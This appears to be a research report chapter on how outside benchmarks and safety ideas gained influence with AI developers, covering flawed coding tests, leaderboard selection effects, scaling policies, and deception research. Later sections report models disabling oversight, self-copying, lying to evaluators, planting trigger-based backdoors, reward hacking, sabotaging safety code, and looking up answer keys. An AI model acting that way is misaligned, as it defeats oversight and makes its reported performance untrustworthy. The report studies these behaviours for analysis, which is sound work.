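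In each task, the model gets the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix. It has to change the code without seeing the tests. The change counts as a solution if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The score is the percentage of tasks solved. Nobody has to read the answers, so anyone who can pay for the model can produce a score. (Even the creators ran GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks, to save money.)

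The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. At this stage the academics controlled everything about the test, but few people used it. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, an interview with John Yang, people mostly ignored SWE-bench until the start-up Cognition launched Devin, an AI software engineer, in March 2024. Someone at Cognition had emailed Yang two weeks earlier to say they had a good number. Cognition reported that Devin had solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, or 13.86%, and other companies soon wanted their own scores.

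In August 2024 OpenAI changed SWE-bench, which it was using as one of several evaluations for the "medium" level of autonomy in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It had found that some tasks were close to impossible. One was based on a report that some software ignored a certain setting. To pass, a model had to add a warning with exact wording that was not in the report.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of them saw a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected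 if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Yang and Carlos Jimenez co-authored SWE-bench Verified, so the company made the changes with cooperation from SWE-bench's creators. Still, few university groups could have hired 93 developers, and a company that would compete on the test was now paying to decide which tasks were fair. SWE-bench had also reached, or very nearly reached, the third degree of adoption within ten months of its release.

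### OpenAI withdraws its support, twice

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model launches. By early 2026, the best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated the remaining failures by auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a model could write a correct fix and still fail because it named the function something else.

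The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a model had trouble with, not a random sample. It works out to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. If nobody can fairly solve those tasks, the highest fair score is about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time, 80.9%.

A model could beat the fair maximum by remembering the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or specific details of the problem description word for word. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

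OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. It could not abolish the test, but its withdrawal made the scores much less useful, because people mainly use them to compare companies. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop reporting the score, since Anthropic held the record.

Outsiders' evidence nevertheless supports the decision. METR found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The grading failed some correct fixes and passed many that a real project wouldn't want. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*, but still runs 484 of the 500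 tasks.

When the leading companies stop reporting a test, everyone else loses a way to compare other models with theirs. A smaller developer that still reports the test can no longer use it to show how far behind it is, or that it has caught up. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) give a score of 90.6 for the Indian model Sarvam-105B on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, but they found no MMLU score for any of the four frontier models they looked at. The frontier developers had a good reason to stop reporting it, since strong models had all come close to the maximum score.

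OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, as a replacement. Scale AI had built it and used the SWE-bench name without Yang's blessing, although he congratulated its creators. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety explains that it moved its public dashboard to the new test because developers were switching to it.

This time, other firms found the faults first. In May 2026 the start-up Datacurve had a language model check the grading of attempts by ten model configurations at 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat reported that about 32% of the verdicts were wrong. The graders had rejected correct solutions in 24% of cases and accepted wrong ones in 8.5%, presumably as shares of all the attempts, since the two figures add up to the total. The test environment also contained each project's full history, including the official fix, which Claude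 Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and had no human check the verdicts, so its figures called for some caution. But in mid-June Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because models had been copying the official fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

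OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27% of the whole test), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34%). The other 445 tasks did not get the same close review. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI retracted the recommendation it had made less than five months earlier. It named no replacement benchmark and asked the wider evaluation community to build one.

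Academics kept control of SWE-bench and went on to publish versions in more programming languages, but they had no say over which version companies reported. OpenAI chose the version for its own launches, and its advice influenced others. OpenAI endorsed SWE-bench Pro, but that test had faults, and two much smaller firms acted on them before OpenAI did.

### Auditing benchmarks by machine

OpenAI's audits took a lot of skilled labour. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave most of this work to an AI agent. For each task, the agent reads the instructions, the test environment and the grading method. It looks for instructions that omit something the grading requires, an environment that lacks a tool the task needs, or grading that fails right answers or passes wrong ones. A fault counts as major if it makes the task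 unsolvable.

In May 2026, a team from Duke, Stanford and the company Together AI published results from an agent that checked 168 benchmarks for faults. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the benchmarks' 34,285 tasks.

Human reviewers checked 56 of the agent's major findings and fully agreed with 73% of them. If that rate held for all its major findings, the 25.7% would fall to about 19%. But the agent also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, had corrected independently. Counting missed faults would raise the share again, so the true figure may not be far from a quarter, although the checks are too small to settle it.

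Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major faults, at 42.2% of tasks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. About half of the problems in the safety tests concerned grading, which often relies on another language model's judgement. This is worrying because these are the tests outsiders most want developers to use in release decisions.

When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, average scores rose by 9.9% and some models changed rank. Removing unsolvable tasks should raise the average. The changes in rank matter more, because they mean that the faulty tasks had lowered some models' scores more than others'.

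The team could examine these benchmarks because they were public. But publication also lets the answers leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the tasks secret reduces this risk, but then very few people can look for mistakes.

### METR's time horizon

Developers can download SWE-bench and run it themselves, but the time horizon measure depends much more on METR, the organisation that invented it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

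Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. METR times human experts on a collection of tasks and has the model attempt each task about eight times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The formula can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

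A model with a two-hour horizon and a b of 0.6 would succeed on about 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 24 minutes, the length at which b × log₂(h/t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The same model can therefore do "two-hour tasks" or "24-minute tasks", depending on how reliable it has to be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports both the 50% and the 80% figure.

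The original paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. This trend made the measure attractive to forecasters, as did its familiar unit of time and the fact that a horizon can keep growing, while most benchmark scores stop at 100%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast of when very powerful AI will arrive. Developers also used the measure. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that if the trend held, by some point in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks.

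Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. If a two-hour horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in two years, to 22 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold, to 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with new tasks, puts the doubling time since 2024 even shorter, at 89 days.

METR has been fairly blunt about the limits of its measure. In January 2026 it published clarifications by one of the original paper's main authors, who thought that many readers overstated the precision of the results (METR 2026). He also explained that the horizon measures the amount of human work an AI system can replace, though it is commonly misread as how long the system can work on its own. A model might finish a "two-hour task" in ten minutes.

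METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that time horizon estimates were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices because the best models now succeeded on most of the tasks. METR had just corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

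An outside critic raised a related problem in the essay *How to game the METR plot*. According to the essay, the best models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. With 14 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. In the two-hour example, success near the middle of the curve falls by about 15 points each time task length doubles, so an error of 13 points would move the horizon by almost a factor of two. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which reduces the error, but only to the extent that the curve has the right shape.

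METR writes or selects the tasks, picks the curve and corrects its own mistakes, so no company is in a position to issue a "Verified" version as OpenAI did with SWE-bench. But METR still needs access to the models. When it moved to new tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

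Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, has no fixed tasks at all. A visitor to its website types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators convert the votes into ratings like those in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. Developers soon wanted to be first on the leaderboard.

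They could also test unreleased models there under false names. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled the site's contests and found that Meta had tried out 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, plus 16 on the one for images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. (The team included researchers from Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the leaderboard.)

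Testing many variants and publishing only the best inflates the score even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Each variant has a 0.9772 chance of scoring less than 2σ above its true level. The chance that all 27 do is 0.9772²⁷, or about 0.54, so there is a 46% chance that at least one scores higher. On average, the best of the 27 scores almost exactly 2σ above its true level.

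If σ is 10 points, the developer gains 20 points without improving anything. That adds only about three votes in a hundred, but it can decide who comes first when the leaders are close. A cap on private variants would have to be very low to remove the advantage, since choosing the best of three already adds about 0.85σ.

This calculation is a simplification. Real variants differ in quality, so the best-scoring one is probably better than the others as well as luckier. The advantage from luck disappears if the leaderboard counts only votes cast after the developer chooses a variant.

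The operators, a company called LMArena by 2025, made a similar point in reply, saying that a variant that ranks first may simply be the best. They also said that they had published their pre-release testing policy in March 2024, and that one developer's decision to submit more models did not make the site unfair to the others. They refused to publish scores for unreleased models because, they said, nobody else could check them, but they agreed to revise how the site chooses which models visitors see.

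The refusal is hard to defend. Outsiders can't check an unreleased model, but publishing the number of variants a developer had tried would let readers correct for the selection effect and would reveal very little about the models.

LMArena had tightened its rules a few weeks earlier, after Meta advertised the rating of a Llama 4 variant tuned for conversation. The version that Meta released ranked much lower. In both episodes, the operators could change the rules but did so only after other people had complained in public.

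### Who owns the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath's problems secret to keep them out of training data, so it matters who has a copy. In January 2025, after a dispute over OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the benchmark, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was preparing to hold back. The two organizations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

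There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But even without training on the problems, a developer that sees them can learn which methods work on questions of that type, and OpenAI's rivals did not have that opportunity.

Epoch AI could at least run the test itself. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25%. When the model came out the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The gap does not imply cheating, because OpenAI had used more computation and a different version of the model, and the sets of problems also differed. But without Epoch AI's run, customers would have had only OpenAI's score, which was for a system they could not buy.

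Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. That is a high error rate for questions that specialists had written and reviewed. Epoch AI was right to publish the correction, but people had already been quoting scores on the uncorrected problems for a year and a half.

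### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and checks developers' scores on puzzles it does not publish. The best score in Agarwal and Jain's August 2026 review was 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context during a long game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models.

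Both figures are accurate, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone comparing how well Astra and Claude work out unfamiliar rules needs scores from the standard harness. Comparing one company's 99.9% with another's 30.2% would be a mistake, because the gap would reflect the companies' software as well as their models. Someone who wants to know what OpenAI's system can do at its best needs the 99.9%. Anyone testing for dangerous abilities also needs to measure a system at its best, since an attacker would use the best software available.

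This problem had come up before, with less attention. In 2024, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on a 300-task version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. In the ARC case, however, an outside body held the puzzles, ran both tests and published both results together, so OpenAI could choose which number to advertise but could not withhold the other.

### Why these tests caught on

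The clearest similarity among these cases is that companies had results to promote: Devin's score on SWE-bench, o3's on FrontierMath, Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, and a new Chatbot Arena leader every few weeks. METR's time horizon is a partial exception, since forecasters did at least as much as developers to spread it.

A company can only advertise progress on a benchmark if models still have room to improve on it. Claude 2's score of 1.96% on SWE-bench looked like a failure in 2023, but because it was so low, the 13.86% that Cognition announced for Devin five months later could look like a breakthrough.

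Each of these measures also produces one number that a reader can understand without knowing how the test works. And each had someone who kept paying for it after the first paper, to run new models, replace bad tasks or answer complaints. The money often came from companies, one reason developers gained influence over tests that outsiders had started.

These case histories cover only successes, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a new benchmark is to catch on. Suppose people publish 1,000 benchmarks, 600 of them with automatic grading, and five become common measures, all from the 600. Fewer than 1% of the automatically graded benchmarks would have caught on, even though every successful one had that feature. Automatic grading might not even have helped, since five benchmarks drawn at random from the 1,000 would all have it about 8% of the time.

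Calculating how often outside benchmarks become common measures requires a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. The closest available is Barres and colleagues' collection of benchmark papers honoured at major conferences, few of which developers or public indices adopted. Benchmarks that fail can also closely resemble those that succeed. MASK had a simple score and a well-known team, and one developer made it a condition of release, but its use still declined. The rate also depends on the date of the count, since in February 2024 there was good reason to count SWE-bench as a failure.

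## Case histories: outside ideas in safety frameworks and alignment tests

SWE-bench and its successors gave companies scores to advertise. Outside researchers have also proposed ideas with less commercial appeal, such as stopping a release because of a bad test result, or testing whether a model deceives the people in charge of it. Ideas are harder to trace than benchmarks, so the evidence here comes mostly from dates, acknowledgements and similarities in wording.

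### The first responsible scaling policies

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the group's earlier name, ARC Evals, asks each developer to state which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections. The developer should also state what would make it too dangerous to kedeploying models or building more capable ones until those protections improve. METR credits much of the content to Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, and thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field.

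Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published the proposal, but Anthropic's announcement credits ARC Evals with originating the idea. Anthropic (2023) also describes its commitments as being in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Companies rarely have a reason to give away credit, so this is good evidence that the idea came from outside.

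The proposal has five components. The table compares them with Anthropic's first policy and with version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

| Component | ARC Evals' proposal | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Specific observations that would show it is unsafe to continue | Numbered safety levels, with a pass mark for the autonomy test | Thresholds described in words, without naming the deciding tests in advance |
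| Protections | The measures needed to contain the risk | A list of measures for the next level | Existing measures continue; beyond them, mostly goals and recommendations to the whole industry |
| Evaluation | Procedures that catch early warnings promptly | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective training compute, and every three months | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Response | Readiness to pause until protections improve | A commitment to pause training or delay deployment | A commitment to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
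| Accountability | Ways for others to verify compliance and criticise the policy | Board approval of changes, results published where possible | Outside review of Risk Reports in narrow circumstances, and of procedures about once a year |

Anthropic's first policy kept all five components but was stricter than the proposal in one respect. ARC Evals suggested an exception for a developer that believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying for regulation. That developer could continue if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, Anthropic broadened the exception in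 2024 to cover cases where any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

ARC Evals had its most direct influence on the autonomy test, which Anthropic designed with the group's advice. The test measured early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours, and a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Passing half of the tasks would trigger stricter safeguards. The test was deliberately sensitive, since a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

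Thirteen months later, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would trigger more testing and preparation but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the capabilities were not dangerous enough to need them. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also stopped specifying evaluations in advance in the 2024 revision, because predefined tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. Both reasons are respectable, but the outsiders' most concrete contribution had lost its automatic effect long before the much more public argument about pausing.

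### Other developers and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

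The signatories included Samsung, the Korean internet company Naver and China's Zhipu, so the idea had by then spread well beyond the companies ARC Evals was advising. The British and South Korean governments probably did more to spread it than the quality of a blog post did, since they had organised the summit and asked companies to sign. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists what these frameworks share, including tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities and plans to explore outside oversight.

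Laws in California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to have frameworks broadly like this, so this is one of the few outside ideas to reach the fourth degree of adoption. But the laws adopted the general form much more than the strict conditions. Karnofsky, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that regulation has not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or pauses. He has found that governments are much more willing to require what companies already do.

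### Anthropic drops the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or that every relevant competitor has strong protections that Anthropic has not yet matched.

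Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes the strictest of its own security standards as "currently not possible".

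Another of Anthropic's reasons was that evaluations could not settle how risky its models were. The models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the answer remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The original proposal had acknowledged that the science of evaluation might not be good enough, and by Anthropic's account this weakness turned out to be serious.

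Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause at great commercial cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. This pressure is a problem for the outsiders' idea as well as for Anthropic, because under these policies the company runs the test or decides what it means, and the more a result would cost the company, the more it wants a different one.

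An outside judge would be one remedy, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly provides for one. METR had already reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions, and Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

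People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the proposal, and that he never thought responsible companies should slow down alone. But Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Outsiders seem to have taken the promise seriously because Anthropic encouraged them to, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

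Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow, and they value the new reports. They also point out that a company facing a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and it is hard to see how version 3.0 fits with the promise they contain about the extreme case. That promise was also voluntary, so Anthropic faced no consequences. Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* again, and the July 2026 edition keeps the section on industry-wide recommendations.

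Voluntary adoption can still improve safety. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy, because a publicly declared goal gave many departments a reason to cooperate. He designed the policy, so he is not a neutral witness, but his explanation is plausible and does not depend on a credible threat to pause. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing, but dropped the commitment that might have stopped it from competing, which its board could do without any outsider's consent.

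### Apollo's tests for deception

Apollo Research instead built tests that developers asked it to run. A typical scenario gives a model a goal and some tools, then lets it discover that the people in charge plan something incompatible with that goal, such as replacing the model. The evaluators check whether the model disables the oversight software or copies itself elsewhere, and then whether it tells the truth when asked. Apollo calls it "scheming" when a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share.

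OpenAI's system card for o1-preview included Apollo's findings in September 2024. In December, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which reports scheming in five models from four developers. When given a strongly worded goal, o1 tried to disable its oversight in about 5% of runs. These results show that a model can behave this way under certain conditions, but not how often it would in ordinary use, because the scenarios make the conflict between the model's goal and its oversight unusually stark.

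Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card in May 2025 and said that later training had largely fixed the problem. This is close to the third degree of adoption, since an outsider gave a recommendation about deployment. But Anthropic did not plan to release the version Apollo tested, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if the advice could have delayed a launch.

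Developers also wrote their own tests of this kind. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five evaluations of whether a model could get around oversight and 11 of whether it understood its own situation. Worry about deceptive AI is much older than Apollo, so resemblance alone cannot prove that DeepMind got the idea from Apollo. The system cards are better evidence of Apollo's influence because they name Apollo and report its findings.

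*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues), a September 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, both measured covert actions by models and tested a way to reduce them. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a set of principles against covert action before answering. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, made up of more than 180 environments that differed greatly from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

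The researchers were careful not to present the thirtyfold reduction as a triumph. The training also made the models more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The edits to o3's reasoning showed that such awareness reduces covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, though the study doesn't establish how much.

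Evaluation awareness later limited Apollo's influence on a release. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment, which was probably the right decision, but Anthropic released the model without one.

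Another objection is that the evidence is weak. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with the 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They think both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and described behaviour in human terms too readily. The joint study partly answers this criticism, because it compares models before and after training and alters their reasoning directly. This was possible only because OpenAI supplied the training and the raw reasoning.

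### What insecure code taught a model

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers, so it did not require that kind of partnership.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the examples concerns ethics, politics or AI. The team then asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The team excluded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned.

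On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It praised tyrants, recommended dangerous activities to bored users and said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. This is the better estimate of how far the effect spreads, because the eight questions were chosen for being revealing.

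Several controls helped to narrow down the cause:

- A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself.
- In another version, the user explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The assistant's answers were identical to those in the main experiment, but the misalignment almost disappeared. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.
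- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests behaved differently. It was much more willing to help with such requests but gave fewer misaligned answers to innocent questions.
- The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It was then misaligned only when that phrase appeared, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

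The team needed fine-tuning access to find the effect in GPT-4o, because the training caused it and prompting the original model would not have revealed it. They also found misalignment in open-weight models, which they could have studied without that access, but it was generally weaker and the answers were less coherent. A result confined to a few open models might have looked like a quirk of those models. Fine-tuning GPT-4o showed that the problem affected a leading commercial product, which presumably gave its developer more reason to investigate.

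OpenAI investigated within four months. Its paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern in GPT-4o's activations associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Betley and colleagues could not have done the activation analysis on GPT-4o, because the fine-tuning service did not reveal activations. But outsiders could still search for a mechanism in open models, where Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect more cleanly. Some of these models had only half a billion parameters, so studying the effect took little compute.

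Anthropic found a related effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). A model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises from Anthropic's own training also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this context largely prevented the other misbehavior, though the model still cheated. This technique closely resembles the computer security class in the outsiders' experiment, and Anthropic said it had started using it to train Claude. An outside finding may therefore have helped change how a developer trains its models without first becoming a standard test.

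### Merit or personal ties

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, suggest that ideas spread through social ties, whereas the account so far assumes that they spread because people found them convincing. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and describe a community whose members share moral convictions, recruit each other and treat each other's work as authoritative. As those members take jobs in companies, universities and government, they bring their ideas with them.

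Responsible scaling policies fit this account well. Karnofsky helped develop the idea as a funder, later joined Anthropic, the first company to adopt it, and led the revision that removed the pause. He has disclosed in his writing that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy excludes outside reviewers who have close personal relationships at the company, so he could not have reviewed it under the current rules.

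The honesty benchmark MASK is another example. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote MASK and directs the Center for AI Safety, has also been a safety adviser to xAI, the one developer that made the test a condition of release.

Emergent misalignment is the best counterexample to the idea that outside work gains influence through friends and funders. The paper passed peer review at a major machine learning conference, other groups could check the result with open models, and OpenAI had to take it seriously regardless of who wrote it. Still, its senior author, Owain Evans, was already well known in the safety community, and a stranger with the same result might have waited longer for attention. SWE-bench came from outside that community and reached OpenAI's safety framework after becoming popular with companies that sold coding tools. The Seoul signatories in Korea and China also fit this explanation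 poorly.

Ties seem to explain why a company adopts an idea early better than whether it keeps the idea. xAI dropped its MASK condition and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, although the ties remained. Ties are also hard to separate from merit, because few people worked on dangerous AI capabilities before 2023. They naturally knew each other, and a company looking for expertise would have had to ask one of them. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community produces and spreads its beliefs, but did not measure which proposals developers accepted. A proper test would need a list of the proposals companies received, including the rejected ones, and some independent judgement of their quality. The companies could compile most of that list from their email.

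## Records of standards bodies: who takes part and what changes

Companies rarely publish the proposals they turn down, but standards bodies keep better records. They issue drafts, invite comments and often name the people who took part. In principle, a reader can compare a draft, a comment and the next version to see whether the comment made a difference.

### How a draft becomes a standard

ISO and IEC write their general AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. A standard goes through roughly these stages:

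1. *Proposal.* A national body suggests a project, and the members vote on whether to start it.
2. *Working draft.* Experts from the national bodies write the text.
3. *Committee draft.* The national bodies comment, and the experts revise until there is consensus. Consensus here means that nobody important to the subject still firmly objects, which is weaker than unanimity.
4. *Enquiry.* The national bodies comment again and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
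5. *Publication.* This follows directly if the enquiry led to no technical changes, and otherwise after a final vote.

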